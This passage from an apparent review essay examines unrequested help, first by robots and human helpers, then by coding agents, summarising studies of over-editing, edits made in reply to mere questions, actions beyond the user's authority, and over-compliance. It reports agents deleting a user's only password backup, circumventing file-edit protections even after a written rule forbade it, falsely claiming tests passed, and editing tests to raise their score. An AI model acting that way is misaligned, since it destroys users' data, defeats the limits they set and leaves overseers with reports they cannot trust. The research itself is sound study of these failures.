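The experiment probably overstates the problem for well-meant help. The partner had put the mission ahead of the participant's safety, whereas Ben took the risk for Anna's sake, or at least thought he did. "I took a chance because I thought you'd rather save the money" might restore more of her trust in his intentions than "I took a chance because the company would rather save it", but Kox and colleagues did not test that difference.

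Studies that measure trust as a single quantity can miss such patterns. *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a Pepper robot. How autonomous the robot seemed affected how sincere people thought it was, but had no significant effect on the other aspects of trust the researchers measured.

### Losing the feeling of control

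The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling events through one's own actions. It can weaken even when a helper does nothing. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo et al. (2020) asked people, after they had acted successfully, how much control they had felt over the outcome. People reported less control when a robot could have acted but hadn't than when they worked alone. This effect did not appear in a second experiment with an air pump that had the same influence on the task as the robot.

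So the loss seems to come from sharing the task with something that might decide on its own to step in. Telling Ben to use his judgement may therefore have a downside for Anna even when he books exactly the train she named. She can't be sure afterwards whether the trip went as planned because she planned it well or because he saw no need to change it.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured what happens when the helper does step in. Their 24 participants used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a small can, and a computer blended their commands with its own:

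a_output = α · a_robot + (1 − α) · a_user

Here a_user is the direction the participant is steering, a_robot is the direction straight to the can, and α is the computer's share of control, from 0 (the participant steers alone) to 1 (the computer steers alone). Suppose the participant steers straight ahead, the can is 90 degrees to the left, and both commands are equally strong. The arm then moves about 18 degrees left of straight ahead when α is 0.25, 45 degrees when it is 0.5, and about 72 degrees when it is 0.75.

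The participants tried five values of α, the computer's share of control, without knowing which value was in use. As the computer's share increased, the arm's path got shorter and the participants felt less in control. Across the 120 trials, a stronger sense of agency went with a longer path (a correlation of 0.52). The computer's share affected both, so the correlation doesn't show that feeling in control makes people steer badly. In some trials with a high α, the path was nearly direct and the sense of agency was still above the neutral point.

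That could follow from the formula. If the participant is already steering straight at the can, the arm goes where she points it at any value of α. Collier and colleagues found that participants had a weaker sense of agency when the angle between their command and the arm's movement was larger. They suggest that a robot could monitor this angle and help less when it grows. That would protect the user's feeling of control, but it would also withdraw help when she is furthest off course and needs it most.

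The computer in this experiment had correct information about which can the person wanted and helped only with the route, but people still felt less in control. A 2024 study by Woźniak and other colleagues, which he describes in his summary, had a similar result with a real humanoid robot that people operated remotely. The more the robot did by itself, the less responsible people felt for the outcome, although its autonomy made them more efficient. Feeling less responsible matters if the person is also supposed to check the robot's work.

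### Who decides what the helper does

A helper's independence may reduce people's control less than somebody else's involvement does. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine four versions of a household robot and rate how much control each would leave them. The table shows their statistical model's predicted ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | The user decides what it does | Somebody else does |
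|---|---|---|
| A person steers the robot | 3.4 (the user steers) | 1.4 (a hired operator steers) |
| The robot acts by itself | 2.5 (the user has taught it) | 1.5 (the manufacturer has programmed it) |

If the user has taught the robot, letting it act by itself lowers the rating by about 0.9. Bringing in a hired operator lowers the rating by 2, and once somebody else is involved, whether the robot acts by itself makes almost no difference. The model predicts ratings 1.25 higher from users who trusted the outsider, which would put the hired operator about level with the robot that the user had taught.

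The operator only carries out tasks that the user has scheduled, so people may feel a considerable loss of control over help they asked for just because a stranger provides it. Not all of that loss should be attributed to initiative. The manufacturer's robot came closest of the four to giving unrequested help, because it could start chores without being told. But it also differed from the taught robot in who had programmed it, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the unasked chores mattered. The sample was also small and young, and none of the participants had used the robots.

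Anna's relationship with Ben fits partly in both columns. He is a separate person, but over years of booking her trips he has learned from her what she likes, so she may see his initiative as an expression of her own preferences. A new colleague who booked the same coach would be more like the hired operator.

### Handing over the next task

People sometimes delegate heavily to a helper even when it leaves them feeling less in control. In the second part of their study, Collier and colleagues gave participants, who had reported a loss of control, a dial for setting α themselves. The average setting was close to the maximum, which gave the computer nearly all of the steering, in about 20% of the 192 trials. It was at zero, which left all of the steering to the participant, in about 5%.

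Most often, though, they did neither. The dial started at 0.5, and in 54% of trials the average setting stayed at or near that value. In two thirds of trials, people did not touch the dial while the arm was moving. Collier and colleagues think that adjusting it while steering may have been too much effort. The choice of starting value may therefore affect how much people delegate more than their own preferences do.

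People don't always want an easier task. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Those who steered it by hand needed more effort than those whose arm worked automatically, but at the end they were more satisfied on average. Steering well is a skill, and a helper who takes over removes the satisfaction of using it. This may matter less for tasks that take little skill, such as booking train tickets.

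People's reactions also depend on what is at stake. Yang and colleagues asked participants to rank the four robots for different chores. For watering plants and fetching the mail, most participants favoured the two robots that act by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves, and they ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. They also wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping than when a person was.

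But *How People's Perception on Degree of Control Influences Human-Robot Interaction*, a doctoral thesis on household robots, found that people preferred a fully autonomous robot for a physical task in which mistakes mattered, even though this left them feeling less in control. The two findings are compatible if people want control to go to whoever they think is more likely to get the task right. A parent knows more about a child's allergies than a robot does, but may trust the robot to carry something heavy or fragile more safely. Anna could likewise let Ben reroute her around strikes in northern Italy and still not want him to move the meeting.

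## Language-model agents that do more than they were asked

Coding agents often raise the same problems as Ben. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands. It can usually change far more than the developer had in mind.

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off orders of €100 or more. An automated test of the shop's code tries an order of exactly €100 and fails. The developer tells an agent, "Fix this failing test by correcting the comparison in the discount function." If the function uses "more than 100" instead of "100 or more", the agent can make that correction. But it might do something else, which would give the developer different things to review.

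| Form of help | What the agent does | What the developer must review |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Corrects the comparison | One line, and that the test passes |
| Sub-help | Corrects the comparison, but a second fault keeps the test failing | What is still wrong |
| Over-help | Corrects the comparison and rewrites the shipping function next to it | The whole rewrite, including behaviour that no test covers |
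| Critical help | Finds that the comparison is right but the order total arrives as €99.99, and corrects the rounding | Whether the diagnosis is right, and what else uses the total |
| Hyper-critical help | Removes the discount because customers can combine it with other offers to get goods for free | Whether the danger is real, who relies on the discount, and how to restore it |

The test passes after literal help, over-help and critical help, so the developer can't tell from a passing test which of them she got. Other parts of the shop's program may also depend on the shipping function. If the rewrite changes what that function returns, the developer may only find out when a customer complains.

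### Repairs that are larger than the fault

To measure unrequested edits, researchers need to know how small the repair could have been. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, made sure of this by breaking working code themselves. They took 400 short Python functions, put one or two small faults into each, and asked models to repair them. Undoing the faults never required changes to more than two lines. They then calculated how much more each model had changed:

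excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the broken code, M is the model's repair, G is the known small repair, and d is roughly the share of the code's words and symbols that differ between two versions. If one of a function's 100 words and symbols is wrong, the known repair scores 0.01. A model that replaces 31 scores 0.31, so its excess is 0.30.

GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, repaired 82% of the functions with an average excess of 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, so a model doesn't have to rewrite a lot of code to repair it well. In one case where a one-line change was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both versions passed all five tests.

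Zhu and colleagues also classified 530 of the largest successful repairs, many of which fell into several categories. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, which is usually over-help. About 63% solved the whole task again instead of repairing the fault, which is closer to critical help. The 35% that changed the function's outputs or its effects on other data may be the most worrying, because these changes can break code elsewhere even when the tests pass.

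The measure agrees well with human judgement. Three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs, and in about 95% of the pairs where a majority agreed, they found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review. In a check of 100 large repairs, a reviewer found unnecessary edits in 82% of the cases the reviewer could decide. The other 18% were large but valid alternative fixes.

Adding a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Models can make smaller repairs when asked, so much of the over-editing seems to come from how they interpret a request. The original wording, "Fix and complete my function", may have encouraged some of it, since a model could reasonably take "complete" as an invitation to add whatever the function seemed to lack.

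### Questions taken as instructions

An agent can also start work when the user has only asked a question. Lim and Neo (2026) tested this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, using 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session off partway through and had a language model continue it as the user. In one scenario, this simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code was slow. Another copy of the same model then judged whether the agent had edited, created or deleted any files while answering.

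Kimi K3 did so in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had made the program continue silently after a failure, and whether another part of the design would create a duplicate task. The agent agreed with both criticisms and edited three files, and its edits included a change the user had never mentioned.

These rates depend on what counts as an edit. A human reviewer checked ten transcripts and disagreed with the judge on three, because the agent had changed only comments or documents, not how the program worked. By the reviewer's standard, only about 55% of the sessions that the judge flagged would count, though ten transcripts are too few for a reliable estimate. Lim and Neo kept the judge's stricter standard because their written rule covered any file.

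Agents have some reason to act on a question, because people often phrase requests that way. A developer who asks "Why is this so slow?" may well want a faster program. In another session, Kimi K3's recorded reasoning included the possibility that the user's question might be "inviting a solution", and the agent then edited the file. But the user was in the middle of a conversation with the agent, so the agent could have answered the question and offered to make the change, which would have delayed the user by a few seconds.

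Developers complain about the same behaviour in ordinary use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent did. A language model identified 16,118, and two human reviewers confirmed about 93% of a sample. In 10.2% of the episodes, the agent went beyond the request. It typically treated a question as permission to change code, or a small task as permission to change the design around it.

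In 39% of these cases of overreach, the agent had also misunderstood what the developer wanted. Such an agent is trying to give literal help, as Ben was when he heard "the 8:00", but the result looks like over-help to the developer.

The figure of 10.2% is a share of the episodes in which developers objected, not the chance that an agent will overreach. Tang and colleagues could not count extra work that developers welcomed, failed to notice or undid without objecting. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, count an unnecessary edit even if the developer would have been glad of it.

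### Actions outside the user's authority

An agent can do more than it was asked without exceeding its authority. If the developer has let the agent edit anything in the shop's code, rewriting the shipping function may annoy her, but it breaks no rule. Deleting her private files would exceed its authority, even if the agent did it to make room for the tests to run.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured actions that go beyond an agent's authority. They call an action overeager if the user hasn't authorised it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place they had listed as sensitive. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only backup of some passwords. The agent can finish the job by deleting the two junk files. Three of the four products tested also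 deleted the backup.

Their benchmark has 500 harmless requests like this, each with a way to complete the task without overstepping. They did about 7,500 runs with different combinations of products and language models. Fixed rules, written before the runs, determined whether the agent had crossed a boundary. In a sample of 50 runs, the rules caught every violation that a human reviewer found, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms.

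The table shows the share of runs with at least one overeager action for the three models that Qu and colleagues tried in all four products.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

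OpenHands asks before it continues, while the other three products are more permissive. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in one product and 1.1% in another, so it makes little sense to call a model overeager without naming the product it runs in. OpenHands also completed at least as many tasks as the others. This suggests that an agent can be more careful without getting less done, although Qu and colleagues excluded OpenHands runs that exceeded the time limit, which may have made its results look better.

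Stating the limits in the request also helped. Qu and colleagues compared 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the request spelled out what the user consented to. Without that statement, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. When they also varied other features of the scenarios, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. The statement may therefore matter a lot in some situations and very little in most.

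*SNARE* (2026), a second benchmark of the same behaviour, reports overeager actions in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. Both benchmarks use scenarios designed to give the agent an opportunity to overstep, so a developer shouldn't expect one in five of her own requests to go wrong. The rates are more useful for comparing agents.

Sometimes an agent can't easily tell whether something is a boundary. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent needed to change a file it had no permission to edit. The three models got round the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, and they may have taken it for a technical fault. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against editing such files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing this entirely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions. Those 13 are much harder to excuse, since the agent could no longer suppose that the user wouldn't mind.

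Developers of these models report similar behaviour. Lim and Neo quote Moonshot AI as saying that its model Kimi K3 shows "excessive proactiveness" when it meets small problems or an unclear request. They also quote system cards, in which companies describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 mentions rare attempts to get around restrictions to achieve "some version" of the user's goal. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes cases where the model went beyond what the user had authorised in order to keep a task running. Both companies found such cases by monitoring their own internal use, so the evidence is realistic, but outsiders can't check it.

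### Doing too little, asking too often and failing to object

Agents also do less than users asked. In 22.6% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' sessions, the agent misreported its own work, for example by falsely claiming that a feature worked or that tests had passed. In these cases the agent often gives sub-help but presents it as literal help. Misreporting was more than twice as common as overreach, and it may be harder to spot, because an unwanted change at least appears in the list of edited files.

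Some agents asked for confirmation even after developers had told them not to. Tang and colleagues count this as a violation of an explicit instruction. Such violations occur in 38.3% of the episodes, but they don't say how many of those involved unwanted questions. Mirsky and colleagues use the example of a personal assistant that manages someone's week to show why it is hard to balance asking and acting. The user may be happy for it to move a routine appointment without asking, but not to cancel an important meeting. A single setting for how often the assistant asks would get one of these cases wrong.

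An agent can fail in a different way by continuing to make the changes a user asks for after the changes have stopped being useful. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 small programs that were already in good shape. A simulated user asked ten times for each program to be refactored, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, and never said what to improve.

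Most of the improvement in code quality came from the first round, but the agents kept editing. They left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds, or about 15%. In the most extreme case, an agent changed code totaling 31 times the size of the original program before first stopping. Agents also resumed editing after declaring the work complete.

Jiang and colleagues call this over-compliance. The user asked for every round of edits, although the result may look like over-help. In the Rome vocabulary, the agent performs the requested action (refactoring) even though it no longer produces its usual result (better code). Ben does the same when he books the 9:00 despite the track works. The user lacks a helper who will object, as the agents did in some of the rounds where they stopped, by saying that the code was already good or asking for a specific goal.

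The simulated user was deliberately unreasonable. A real developer who asks for the tenth time has presumably seen the previous nine results and still wants something, so it isn't absurd for an agent to keep trying. It is harder to defend an agent that says there is nothing left to improve and then makes more changes. In a smaller test, giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason didn't solve the problem. At higher reasoning settings, it more often removed things it had added or restored things it had deleted.

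### Whether training rewards extra work

Developers train many coding models by rewarding them when their code passes tests. A one-line repair and a 60-line repair earn the same reward if both pass. Zhu and colleagues tried different rewards on a small four-billion-parameter model. When they rewarded only correct repairs, the model's average excess was 0.189. When they also penalised unnecessary edits, it was 0.050, and the share of successful repairs was slightly higher (78.2% compared with 73.5%).

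The full reward for a repair that passes the tests is 0.1 minus the excess, while a repair that fails gets −0.2. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores worse than one that fails. A developer who has to review thousands of changes might agree with that ranking, but one whose shop is losing orders would probably prefer the bulky repair that works. The right penalty depends on who asked for the repair, much as the burden of answering a question depends on who has to answer it.

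The experiment shows that a reward can teach restraint, but not that existing models over-edit because of how companies trained them. Moonshot AI suspects that training on long tasks made Kimi K3 too proactive, and Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards may favour finished, working code because it is easier to measure than obedience to a developer's instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but neither source tests them.

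User ratings could have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues connect over-compliance with sycophancy, a model's tendency to say or do what seems likely to please the user. If people give higher ratings to answers that look thorough or agreeable, a model trained on those ratings could learn to add work and avoid objections. But Jiang and colleagues measured only the editing, so their results don't show that ratings caused it.

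### What developers' written rules ask for

AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It separately addresses mistakes in carrying out a task, and says the model can limit their impact by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds.

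This is sensible advice for the failing test. If the agent wrongly assumes that the developer would like a tidier shipping function, she has an unwanted rewrite to review, but if it wrongly assumes that nobody needs the discount, the shop breaks its promise to customers. The agent should be much more willing to ask about the discount than about how to write the comparison, since either way of writing it does what she wants.

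The Model Spec also has a "chain of command", which determines whose instructions take priority when those of OpenAI, a business using the model and an individual user conflict. This could decide what the agent should do if the shop forbids changes to tests and the developer asks for one. It doesn't determine how much nearby code belongs to "fix this failing test", because there is only one instruction. OpenAI expects agents to fill in such details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. OpenAI has also said it wants the model to understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and give critical feedback when appropriate.

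Anthropic relies more on describing the character it wants its model to have. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, plays a central part in training, and has final authority over the company's other guidance on Claude's character. A description of character can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for, which is useful because requests leave so much unspecified. But a developer will find it harder to predict from such a description whether the agent will change her shipping function.

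Both documents state a company's aims, and the system cards show that models sometimes fall short of them. A developer choosing an agent would learn more from a test of the product she plans to use, with the permissions she plans to give it.

### What users say they want

Many people seem happy to delegate much of a task as long as they keep some say. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios across nine areas of life, and each person rated one from each area. People were more willing to delegate travel and communication than physical health, mental health or work.

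People wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money. They wanted less when they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Privacy concerns varied a lot between areas, but they didn't predict how much automation people wanted once the analysis controlled for the other factors.

In their own words, participants often described an arrangement that Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy. The agent does much of the work, while the person stays involved, oversees it or has the final decision. Under this arrangement, an agent could propose or even prepare critical help, but not carry it out unasked. However, participants were describing imagined agents, and they might care less about the final decision after approving many bookings.

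People can also keep some control over the work by watching the agent and joining in. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers worked with an agent in a shared design program, where they could see each change as the agent made it. They could spot misunderstandings early and prepare the next part of the job while the agent worked. Several wanted to correct the work directly, because showing the agent what they meant seemed easier than explaining it.

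But the agent sometimes misread or reversed the designers' edits, which discouraged them from stepping in. A designer who makes one button blue may want all the buttons blue, or only that one, or may be trying out something unrelated to the agent's task. An agent that then changes every button risks over-help, and one that changes the button back undoes her decision.

Son and colleagues then built an agent that tracks the user's actions and works out whether each one should change its plan. Twelve designers used it over two days. In about a third of 255 exchanges, they worked at the same time as the agent, sometimes finishing parts of its task themselves or developing their own copy of its unfinished work. They also formed new preferences when they saw the work in progress, so no agent could have learned those preferences by asking at the start.

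### When extra work serves the agent's score

An agent could also make the shop's failing test pass by editing the test so that an order of exactly €100 should get no discount. If the shop has recently changed its policy to "more than €100", the test was out of date, and the agent has given critical help by correcting it. If the agent has misread the policy, it has made a well-meant mistake. But if it changed the test because its training rewarded passing tests, and would have done so whatever the policy was, it was pursuing its own score and wasn't helping the developer in the Rome sense.

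The edit is the same in all three cases. Lim and Neo similarly distinguish overeagerness, which they define as going too far while trying to achieve the user's goals, from sabotage or scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals. Qu and colleagues also exclude reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. But their rules record only what an agent did, so they can't establish why it did it in any particular run.

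These motives are hard to tell apart because developers try to make them coincide in training. An agent trying to write working code and an agent trying to get a high score will both correct the comparison if that is the easiest way to pass the test. They behave differently only when what scores well differs from what the developer wants. A researcher could give the agent a test that contradicts a clearly stated policy and tell it that the policy matters more than passing the test. If the agent still changed the code to pass, it would be pursuing the score.

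A developer can't run that experiment on every request, but she can ask the agent to list any changes it makes to tests and the reason for each. If the agent writes "I changed the expected price because the policy now says more than €100", she can check that against the policy. She would need to, because an agent trying to get a high score could write the same sentence.
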